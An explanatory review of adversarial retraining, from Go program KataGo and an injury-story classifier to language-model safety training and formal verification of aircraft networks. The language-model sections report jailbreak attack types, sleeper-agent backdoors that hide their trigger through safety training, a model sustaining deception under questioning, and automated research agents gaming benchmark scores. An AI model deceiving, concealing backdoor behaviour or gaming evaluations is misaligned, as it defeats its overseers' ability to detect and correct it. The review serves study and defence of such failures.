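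In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo seems to play as if it could then recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. The attacker uses the extra move to save a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. A human player could defend by not offering the two stones.

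Retraining on cyclic positions probably did not create this weakness. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network won no games against the June 2022 network, even at only four visits per move, but the attacker may have learned to set up the trick only against the opponent it trained on. Blocking cyclic attacks may have led attackers to find a fault that was already there.

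### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had retrained on positions from a few attacks in only a tiny share of games. Tseng and colleagues tested whether many rounds of retraining with more adversarial games would work better. Their procedure resembles the min-max training used for images, but each search for an attack took between eight months and more than three years of processor time instead of a few gradient steps.

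They started from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they first retrained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo. In trial runs, much more adversarial data had often weakened KataGo's ordinary play, while much less had slowed its learning of the defence.

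KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits, though it seldom reached 100%. With at least 16 visits, it also usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to having kept the games from every previous round in the training data, which they had not planned to do.

The retraining made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of games against the network from the ninth round. This loss matters little against people, since the retrained network was still far beyond human level.

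After the ninth round, the researchers trained one more attacker, which KataGo never trained against. It won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against opponents with at most 512 visits. The attacker took 26% as much computing as the final KataGo, counting everything that went into each.

Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Researchers can only establish an upper limit, because a better attack method might need less. For a 50% win rate, the limit is at most the computing used to train the victim, since repeating that training produces an opponent that wins half the games. An attacker that wins 59% of games with about a quarter of that computing is therefore much more efficient than repeating the victim's training.

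The researchers also trained two attackers outside the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings. It had no access to the intermediate KataGo networks but still discovered a cyclic attack. The researchers named this attacker after "atari", the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in atari.

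*Iterated adversarial training*, another page by the team, explains that this attacker first encourages KataGo to build bamboo joints. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays at one point, the owner can connect the pairs by playing at the other. Late in the game, the attacker threatens to split a joint that is part of the ring. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, which fills the ring's own last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the exposed attacking stones instead.

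At 512 visits, this attacker won 81% of games with less than 5% of KataGo's computing, but at 4,096 visits it won only 4%. Over the same increase in visits, the win rate of the second attacker, which spends its first few moves passing, fell from 91% to 5%.

### Changing the network's architecture

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness might come from its convolutional network. Such a network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so it may have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and this rule could fail on a large ring. All the other programs known to be vulnerable to the attack probably used convolutional networks too.

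Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, an architecture that can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at the level of the best professionals. The original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it by hand and found this cyclic attack easier to carry out than those on the retrained KataGo networks.

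In one position on a smaller board, Black was winning, but the transformer's average estimate of White's winning chance was 79.9% at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. In the original position, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate to 6.5%. So the network's error was specific to the ring, and search could correct it when the capture was close enough.

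This rules out convolution as the only cause. A much deeper transformer might still do better, since this one had only 16 layers. Tseng and colleagues also describe Wu and colleagues' 2024 ResTNet, a hybrid of the two architectures. It played better than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of cyclic positions from the 2023 attack more reliably, but it still made errors. Because these positions were fixed, the result gives little evidence of how ResTNet would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

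### Why new attacks kept working

One explanation is that KataGo trained against too few attacks. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to defend against them. In several rounds, the researchers stopped training the attacker before it could beat KataGo at more than a few dozen visits, so KataGo next trained against a weak opponent. Because KataGo needed little compute to learn to resist each fixed attack, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks.

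The similarity of the attacks is a problem for this explanation. All nine rounds used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to defend against one can defend against nearly all of them. If KataGo had learned the general idea that a ring needs liberties like any other group, a new shape inside the ring should not have mattered.

The network seems to have learned part of the idea. In Wang and colleagues' study, changing one stone to break a ring strongly changed the responses of a few channels deep in the network, and retraining had altered those same channels in a similar way. The network from the ninth round also lost only 5% of games to a cyclic attacker it had never trained against, the one built to beat the December 2023 network. KataGo's defence against this attacker improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off, so more rounds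 of the same kind might have added little.

The correction carried over less well in the other direction. The final attacker from the nine rounds had never trained against the December 2023 network, yet it beat that network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two separate retraining programmes evidently left some of the same weakness in place.

An incomplete idea of rings cannot explain the gift attack, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be a deeper cause. When a program plays only against itself, both sides share its misjudgements. If it misjudges rings as safe, neither side will try to capture one, and the games will contain few examples that could correct the error. In the training runs for the transformer and a small convolutional network, vulnerability to the original attacker increased as ordinary play improved.

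Self-play can also leave more ordinary gaps. In one game, the professional Ryan Li beat the transformer with the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence in one corner. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers corrected by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The transformer's training did not include these positions. Better coverage fixed the gap in KataGo, but this gap was much narrower than the one behind the cyclic attacks. An opening sequence has a recognisable starting point and a limited number of main lines, while a ring can form almost anywhere on the board and in many shapes.

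These explanations are compatible. Self-play would rarely create the positions that teach a general rule about rings, and a small collection of attacks could let the network fit the shapes in those attacks without learning that rule. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by training a program from the start against a varied group of opponents. Tseng and colleagues recommend such methods but did not test them.

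A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the experiments, proposed another explanation: the new attacks might put the disaster too many moves ahead for the network or the search to find it in time. KataGo's developer replied that the "atari" attack and the attack on the transformer were still attacks on cyclic groups. Limited search still plays a part. In the gift attack, KataGo needs to look only a few moves ahead, which may explain why this attack weakens so quickly as visits increase. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

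### What retraining achieved

Retraining made KataGo harder to beat. Before retraining, the network lost 72% of games even with 10 million visits, while none of the attacks on retrained versions won more than 56% at 65,536 visits. The two separate attackers trained after the nine rounds won no more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in win rate took more computing against the retrained May 2023 network than against the original.

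The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer variants still worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack by hand when the network used 512 visits. But Pelrine succeeded against the same network on the third attempt, even at 4,096 visits, using an attack with a larger ring that was developed against the May 2024 network.

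After 500 GPU-days of training, the "atari" attacker was winning over 60% of games against the retrained KataGo at 256 visits. The original attacker had needed more compute than that to learn to exploit the network before retraining. Retraining therefore helped mainly when KataGo also searched deeply, and it gave little protection at a few hundred visits.

One attacker's failure at high visits is weak evidence that a network is safe. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The "atari" attacker stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, and its training curve doesn't show whether it would have made a similar leap. The final attacker from the nine rounds showed that the same network could be beaten at 65,536 visits.

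The compute a developer needs also depends on whether the developer has to find the attacks. Each defence in the nine rounds took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, and each new attack between 238 and 1,195. If outsiders reveal their attacks by using them, the developer only has to train a defence after each one. A developer who must be secure before the first real attack has to find the attacks as well, and even after nine rounds an outsider could still respond with a new one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning, which would remove the attacker's advantage of training against a frozen copy.

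### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed since these experiments. In May 2024, its developers began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to adapt their software. KataGo 1.16.5, released in May 2026, added experimental support for training transformers. The earlier vision transformer lost games, which is a reason to doubt that switching to transformers alone would remove the cyclic weakness.

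Shin's victory in July 2026 does not settle whether the correction holds against new attacks either. The press reports describe careful territorial play and one large fight in the centre, and do not mention a cyclic attack. They indicate KataGo's strength in ordinary games, but the 2022 network was also far stronger than any human when it lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat. A proper test of a current network would need a new attacker trained against it, with enough computing to get past the early plateaus. KataGo would also need to search as deeply as it does in normal use.

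## Retraining text classifiers and language models

Text has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine which moves are legal and who has won. A small perturbation seldom changes what an image shows, but adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. An engineer therefore can't assume that every small edit to a sentence preserves its label, and a person usually has to read and label each altered text.

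Exhaustive search is also impossible. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ways to add ten tokens to a message.

### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training on a story-writing task. Their system received three sentences from a story and had to add one more without introducing any new physical injury to a character. A language model with 2.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on fan fiction, wrote candidate sentences. A classifier with 304 million weights then scored each candidate from 0 to 1 and rejected those above a threshold. Accepting a sentence that introduced an injury counted as a catastrophic failure.

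A lower threshold lets through fewer sentences about injuries, but it also rejects more harmless sentences and may leave only dull ones. To find how low the threshold could be set, the researchers paid people to compare filtered completions with unfiltered ones. If people preferred the filtered completions 50% of the time, filtering did not reduce quality. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which this rate was still above 48% with 95% confidence, about 0.002. At that threshold, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. False alarms do little damage in this task because the language model can write another sentence.

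The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each.

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that they believed contained an injury but that scored below 0.05.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
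3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. Human labels were essential because labellers marked only 46% of the handwritten training examples as injurious, although the writers had believed all of them were. Labellers marked 21% of the automatic paraphrases as injurious, so copying a label from the original to its paraphrase would often have been wrong.

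Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so all the classifiers trained on the same number of snippets. Any gain must therefore come from the kind of examples, not their number. The first power-grid study lacked this control.

Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 for the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% interval: 31 to 67). Training on the first two kinds of attack also made the tool-assisted attack slower, so the correction partly carried over. But when contractors found examples that the last classifier got wrong, the earlier classifiers got them wrong nearly as often, so retraining had evidently left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones.

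Retraining did no visible harm to ordinary performance. On 100,033 new snippets, the first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and their false-alarm rates were 25.5% and 24.5%. Because each missed only two injuries, the test could hardly have detected an improvement either.

One researcher rated ten failures per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found the later classifiers' failures somewhat less blatant. For example, the first classifier accepted a sentence revealing that a character had lost a hand, while the last accepted one that only implied an earlier death. But when members of the team used the tool themselves, they still found failures that described direct injuries, so the contractors' milder examples partly reflected how they searched.

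In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research, which ran the project, later acknowledged that it had fallen short of its aim of building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. It had hoped to give the first demonstration of a network avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. A person with half an hour and a suitable tool could still find a failure, so the project showed only that retraining makes failures harder to find.

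### The cost of attack and defence

A developer who relies on people to find every failure can collect only a few thousand. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used automatic attacks instead, which let them measure both attack and defence by the amount of computing used. Their main attack adds ten tokens to a message and keeps adjusting them until the classifier makes a mistake. The added tokens seldom change the correct label. The researchers designed two of their tasks so that the label could not change, and they checked samples from the others by hand.

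Researchers tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights on six classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time but a model with 12 billion weights less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

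Chat models that had already received safety training became steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack as their size increased. But *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested three models from the same family on a different set of requests, describes its results as in line with earlier findings that size alone does not consistently help.

Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 adversarial and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary data usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

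Training against the main attack also protected models of every size against a weaker attack that builds its text differently. When the added text appeared near the end of the message instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. No model reliably resisted the attack when the text appeared at the beginning.

To compare costs, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. For each model size, the relationship was roughly

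$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled the compute used for training would only force the attacker to double the compute used for the attack. At any fixed model size studied, the attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides double their compute.

This formula leaves out one advantage for the defender, who trains the model once while the attacker spends computing on every message. In one spam experiment, adversarial training reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%, using 0.001% of the computing that had gone into pretraining, the model's initial training on general text. The attack used about 0.0001% of pretraining computing on each message, so attacking ten messages took about as much computing as the whole defence. This helps against a spammer who needs to get thousands of messages through, but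 not much against someone who needs to succeed only once.

With the same amount of computation used for defence, larger models also took more computation to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computation than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from models that are small by 2026 standards and assumes that attackers don't find more efficient methods.

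### Perturbing activations instead of words

Automatic attacks on text take a lot of computation because they cannot vary words continuously, as they can pixel values. An attack has to try replacements, run the model on each and keep the best. Inside the model, however, text becomes lists of numbers called activations, which each layer passes to the next, and an attack can vary these continuously. Latent adversarial training uses attacks of this kind.

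Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start with a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Let $f$ be the model's early layers and $g$ the rest. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big).$$

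Training then adjusts the weights to lower $L(g(f(x)+\delta^*),y)$, so that the model refuses even when the change is applied. The search uses projected gradient descent, as for images, and in practice the researchers perturbed four layers at once. They also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The last column gives the rates for refusal training combined with perturbations of both the activations and the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

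| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automatically optimised text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

None of these attacks perturbs activations, so robustness learned by perturbing them carried over to text. The training took nine times as much computing as refusal training alone, and the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. This experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of perturbation, but one on the older Llama 2 does, and it found that adding activation changes to embedding changes gave the best average robustness. The combined method also matched or beat training on optimised text on all but one measure,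 with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader, and they estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successes had actually failed, so the true attack success rates may be lower. However, they also found prompts by hand that still produced harmful answers. The activation budget also doesn't correspond clearly to a limit on text. Some changes within the budget match no possible text, and an unusual prompt may move the activations further than the budget allows.

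### Planted behaviour that survives retraining

Latent adversarial training was also a response to an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents". They trained language models to have a backdoor, a hidden harmful response to a trigger in the prompt, such as a sign that the year was 2024. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoor could persist through standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it seemed safe in tests but still acted harmfully when the real trigger appeared.

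A harmful behaviour can survive retraining whenever the retraining examples don't contain its trigger. Suppose a tester finds prompts similar enough to the trigger to set off the behaviour, and a developer trains the model to respond safely to them. The model can achieve a low loss either by giving up the behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger. Neither the training data nor a test that uses similar prompts can distinguish between these outcomes.

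The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment shows that retraining can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that ordinary training would produce one. This limitation matters less for poisoned models, since an attacker who can insert text into training data can also plant a backdoor.

The survey also reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. The model was intended for general use, but the deception persisted within a conversation, which is different from persisting through retraining.

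Sheshadri and colleagues present latent adversarial training as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. They tested it on five models in which another group had planted backdoors, not on Hubinger and colleagues' models. They assumed that the developer knows roughly what the harmful behaviour looks like but not what triggers it. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones.

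Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, did little. In one model, the score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference training, and to 2.7 when the researchers also perturbed the model's activations. These perturbations can produce the harmful behaviour without the trigger, so training can act on that behaviour directly. In another model, the score with the trigger rose only from −4.6 to 0.0, compared with 3.9 without it, so the backdoor was much weaker but the trigger still affected the score.

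### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Retraining may also hide knowledge without erasing it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested "unlearning", which is training meant to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. They retrained each unlearned model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the removed material. On average, this restored 75% of the test performance lost in unlearning, or 60% if the unlearning had included latent adversarial training. Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it this way.

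Another approach is to filter the material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into openly released models. The reasoning follows from the unlearning results, where a few examples could bring back knowledge that a model still held. A model that never learned the material would have to be taught it.

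Filtering works only for topics that developers identify before pretraining, and a mistake is expensive to correct because they would have to pretrain the model again. The filter also has to detect the same knowledge in different forms. In an appendix, *Deep Ignorance* gives instructions for having a language model turn a dense scientific document into a lecture or a multiple-choice exam, and a filter that detected only research papers would miss both. A filter that is too broad also removes harmless science. Filtering cannot stop a user from putting the missing information into the prompt.

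Filtering training data also works poorly against failures such as flattery or deception, because these depend on how a model uses what it has learned. A model must learn what a false statement is to avoid making one.

### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain models against ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and data for a model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method could run for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and they could not copy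 answers from a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose these benchmarks to test the same kind of failure in a new setting. The results therefore show that the corrections carried over to new cases of a known problem, but not that they would carry over to different problems.

Corrections generalized much less when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, one method closed 71% of the gap between the original score and a perfect score on the target benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another. Similar experiments on harmful requests also produced almost no average improvement on unseen benchmarks. A model can evidently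 learn the style of one test without learning the general rule, much as KataGo learned to resist particular rings.

Nearly all the methods combined new training data with a particular training objective. To find out whether the data or the objective mattered more, the researchers restricted the agents' choices for sycophancy.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
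| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus a term that matches the outputs of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Better data alone achieved little here, even though the agents could write templates and could sample answers from the model. The experiment used one small model with one run per condition, and the researchers did not repeat the test on unseen cases. Across the ten failures, methods with more training examples did not generally score higher.

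Data gave a more favourable result in a separate experiment, where agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, they found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the early version's score in a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agents optimised for this audit directly, so the score doesn't show how the model would do on unseen cases.

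The corrections had side effects that the main checks could miss. Accuracy at following detailed instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Chen and colleagues tried to reject methods that damaged general ability, but their tests were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. In runs on larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. One rejected method scored more than twice as high on safety as the best one that passed.

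The agents sometimes cheated as well. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Ten used training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these were among the methods the researchers reported.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain systematic mistakes that both people and other agents miss, because much of the work involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that benchmarks already measure, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to harder research. They also did not test whether the corrections last through extensive further training on other tasks.

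## Checking a retrained network before it is used

Developers usually test a retrained network on the attacks used in retraining, and it usually passes, but this is weak evidence that the network is safe. The Go program KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but newly trained attackers still beat it. Standard robustness scores can also mislead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, found that common robustness metrics are poor predictors of performance under real attacks.

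Developers can check a retrained network by trying to prove that it satisfies a written rule and by comparing its outputs with those of the old network, input by input. Regulators may also want evidence about the data and the retraining process.

### Proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

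A network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the one with the lowest score is chosen. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had failed, the simulations could not have ruled out a failure rate of 2 in a million at 95% confidence. Simulations also leave gaps between the tested points, where a network can behave differently from the table.

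*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searches whole regions of inputs for one that breaks a rule. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU function that relates them. It finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then corrects the pairs that violate the ReLU function one at a time. If it has to correct the same pair five times, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off. If it finds values that satisfy everything, they give an input that breaks the rule. If every case ends in a contradiction, the rule holds throughout the region.

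A general solver using a mixed-integer encoding like the one for the power grid solved three of eight simple test problems within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight. Katz and colleagues then checked ten rules, seven of which appear in the table.

| Rule | Networks checked | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
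| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
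| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved that the other three rules hold, each for one network. The violation of the last rule in the table was a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table on the input that Reluplex found. Simulations had already shown this error, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

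The 35 violations of the second rule occurred because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the rule was wrong, and retraining the networks to obey it would have changed acceptable behaviour.

A proof can also be less reassuring than it sounds. The rule about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and closing speeds of about 1,940 feet per second or more. The aircraft would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The proof rules out an absurd advisory at that moment, but the decisions that could prevent a collision come much earlier.

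### Verify, retrain, verify again

Retraining on a single counterexample may leave others nearby, so the developer has to run the verifier again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) analyse this loop of retraining and verification in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*.

1. A verifier searches the whole input region for the worst violation of the rule.
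2. If there is none, the loop ends with a proof that the network obeys the rule.
3. Otherwise, the developer adds the violating input to a list and adjusts the weights until the network obeys the rule at every input on the list, with as little loss of performance as possible.
4. The verifier checks the adjusted network.

If the loop ends, the developer has a proof that covers every input in the region, including inputs that no attack tested. The nine rounds of retraining in Go could not give such a proof.

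The loop of finding counterexamples and retraining on them may never end. Boetius and colleagues prove that it ends for linear models and single neurons. For these models, the worst violation is always at a corner of the input box. The number of corners is finite (32 for a box with five inputs), so the verifier eventually runs out of new counterexamples. In a network with several layers, the worst violation can lie anywhere in the box and can move whenever the weights change. Nobody had proved whether the loop always ends for such networks when the input region is bounded. Boetius and colleagues also constructed a network with an unbounded input region for which the loop can run forever.

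The choice of counterexample matters too. Suppose a model computes $\theta - x$, where $\theta$ is its only weight, and the rule is that the output must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1. The correct repair is $\theta = 1$. If the verifier returns the worst violation, $x=1$, one repair is enough. But many verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Starting from $\theta=0$, such a verifier might return

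$$x=\tfrac16,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac{3}{10},\ \tfrac13,\ \ldots$$

If each repair raises $\theta$ only enough to correct the latest counterexample, $\theta$ approaches ½ and never reaches 1. The model therefore never satisfies the rule, even though every repair succeeds.

This problem did not show up in practice when Boetius and colleagues repaired ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier with both kinds of verifier. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer, so stopping at the first violation was usually faster overall. On the digit classifier, a gradient-based attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier. A developer can therefore retrain against a fast attack until it finds nothing more, and only then run the verifier. In the experiments, the verifier often found violations that the attack had missed.

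The loop can also stop without success because the verifier runs out of time, as Reluplex did on 5 of its 171 checks, or because the adjustment fails to find weights that satisfy the whole list. Retraining that only adds counterexamples to the training set lowers the average loss but doesn't guarantee that the network gets each one right.

### Certified training

Boetius and colleagues mention certified training as an alternative when the only requirement is robustness to small changes. The developer calculates an upper bound on the loss over the whole box around each training input and trains the network to lower that bound. Unlike the loss an attack finds, the bound can never be lower than the true worst-case loss. Giraud and colleagues use the same principle for their power-flow networks.

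The simplest way to get a bound is interval arithmetic, the same layer-by-layer calculation of limits as in the first grid study. The bound can be far too loose. Suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute $\max(x,0)$, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1 because it uses only the range of each neuron, which is 0 to 1.

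A robust network can still have a loose bound. Certified training favours networks with tight bounds, which makes the final proof easier but restricts the choice of weights and can reduce ordinary accuracy. The bound can cover every input that matters when a rule concerns one fixed region, such as an ACAS Xu rule, but for photographs it covers only boxes around the training images, so each new image needs its own proof.

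### Repairing the weights directly

A developer may be unable to retrain a network, for instance because the original training data contained medical records and no longer exists. Fine-tuning on the failures alone needs less data, but the network may then make errors on inputs it previously got right. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) instead calculate the smallest change to one layer that corrects every failure in a given list.

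Changing a weight also changes which neurons are on, so the output doesn't respond linearly. Using two copies of the network avoids this problem. One copy keeps its old weights and determines which neurons are on. The other, whose weights can change, uses this on/off pattern to compute the output. For a given input, the output then depends linearly on the changes to any one layer. A standard linear program can find the smallest sufficient change to that layer, or prove that no change to it will work.

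One test of this repair method used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with about 728,000 weights, restricted to nine classes. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs but only 18.6% accurate on 752 unaltered photographs chosen because modern networks often misclassify them. Repairing the network to classify all 752 correctly took eight and a half minutes and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning it to the same result took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered that accuracy by 13.4 to 15.4 points.

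This comparison somewhat favours direct repair, because the 5.3 points come from the layer with the smallest loss. For two of the ten layers, the method proved that no repair existed, and for another it ran out of time. The photographs had no common feature, so the researchers could not test whether the repair helped with similar failures.

The test used handwritten digits obscured by artificial fog. Each repair covered a set of lines, each containing every image between a clear digit and its foggy version. The repaired network provably classifies all of these images correctly, although there are infinitely many. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 10,000 foggy test digits and on the same digits without fog.

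| Method | Foggy digits, 10 lines | Clear digits, 10 lines | Foggy digits, 100 lines | Clear digits, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of layer 2 | +30.7 | −1.3 | +42.9 | −2.4 |
| Repair of layer 3 | +32.1 | −5.7 | +46.0 | −5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, high learning rate | +4.2 | −56.0 | +37.7 | −31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, low learning rate | +27.5 | −8.3 | +60.0 | −3.2 |

Direct repair was clearly better with 10 lines, but with 100 lines, well-chosen fine-tuning generalised better to new foggy digits and did little more damage than repairing layer 2. The smallest change to the weights therefore does not always generalise best. Fine-tuning also depended heavily on its settings, so a developer may have to try many before finding one that works.

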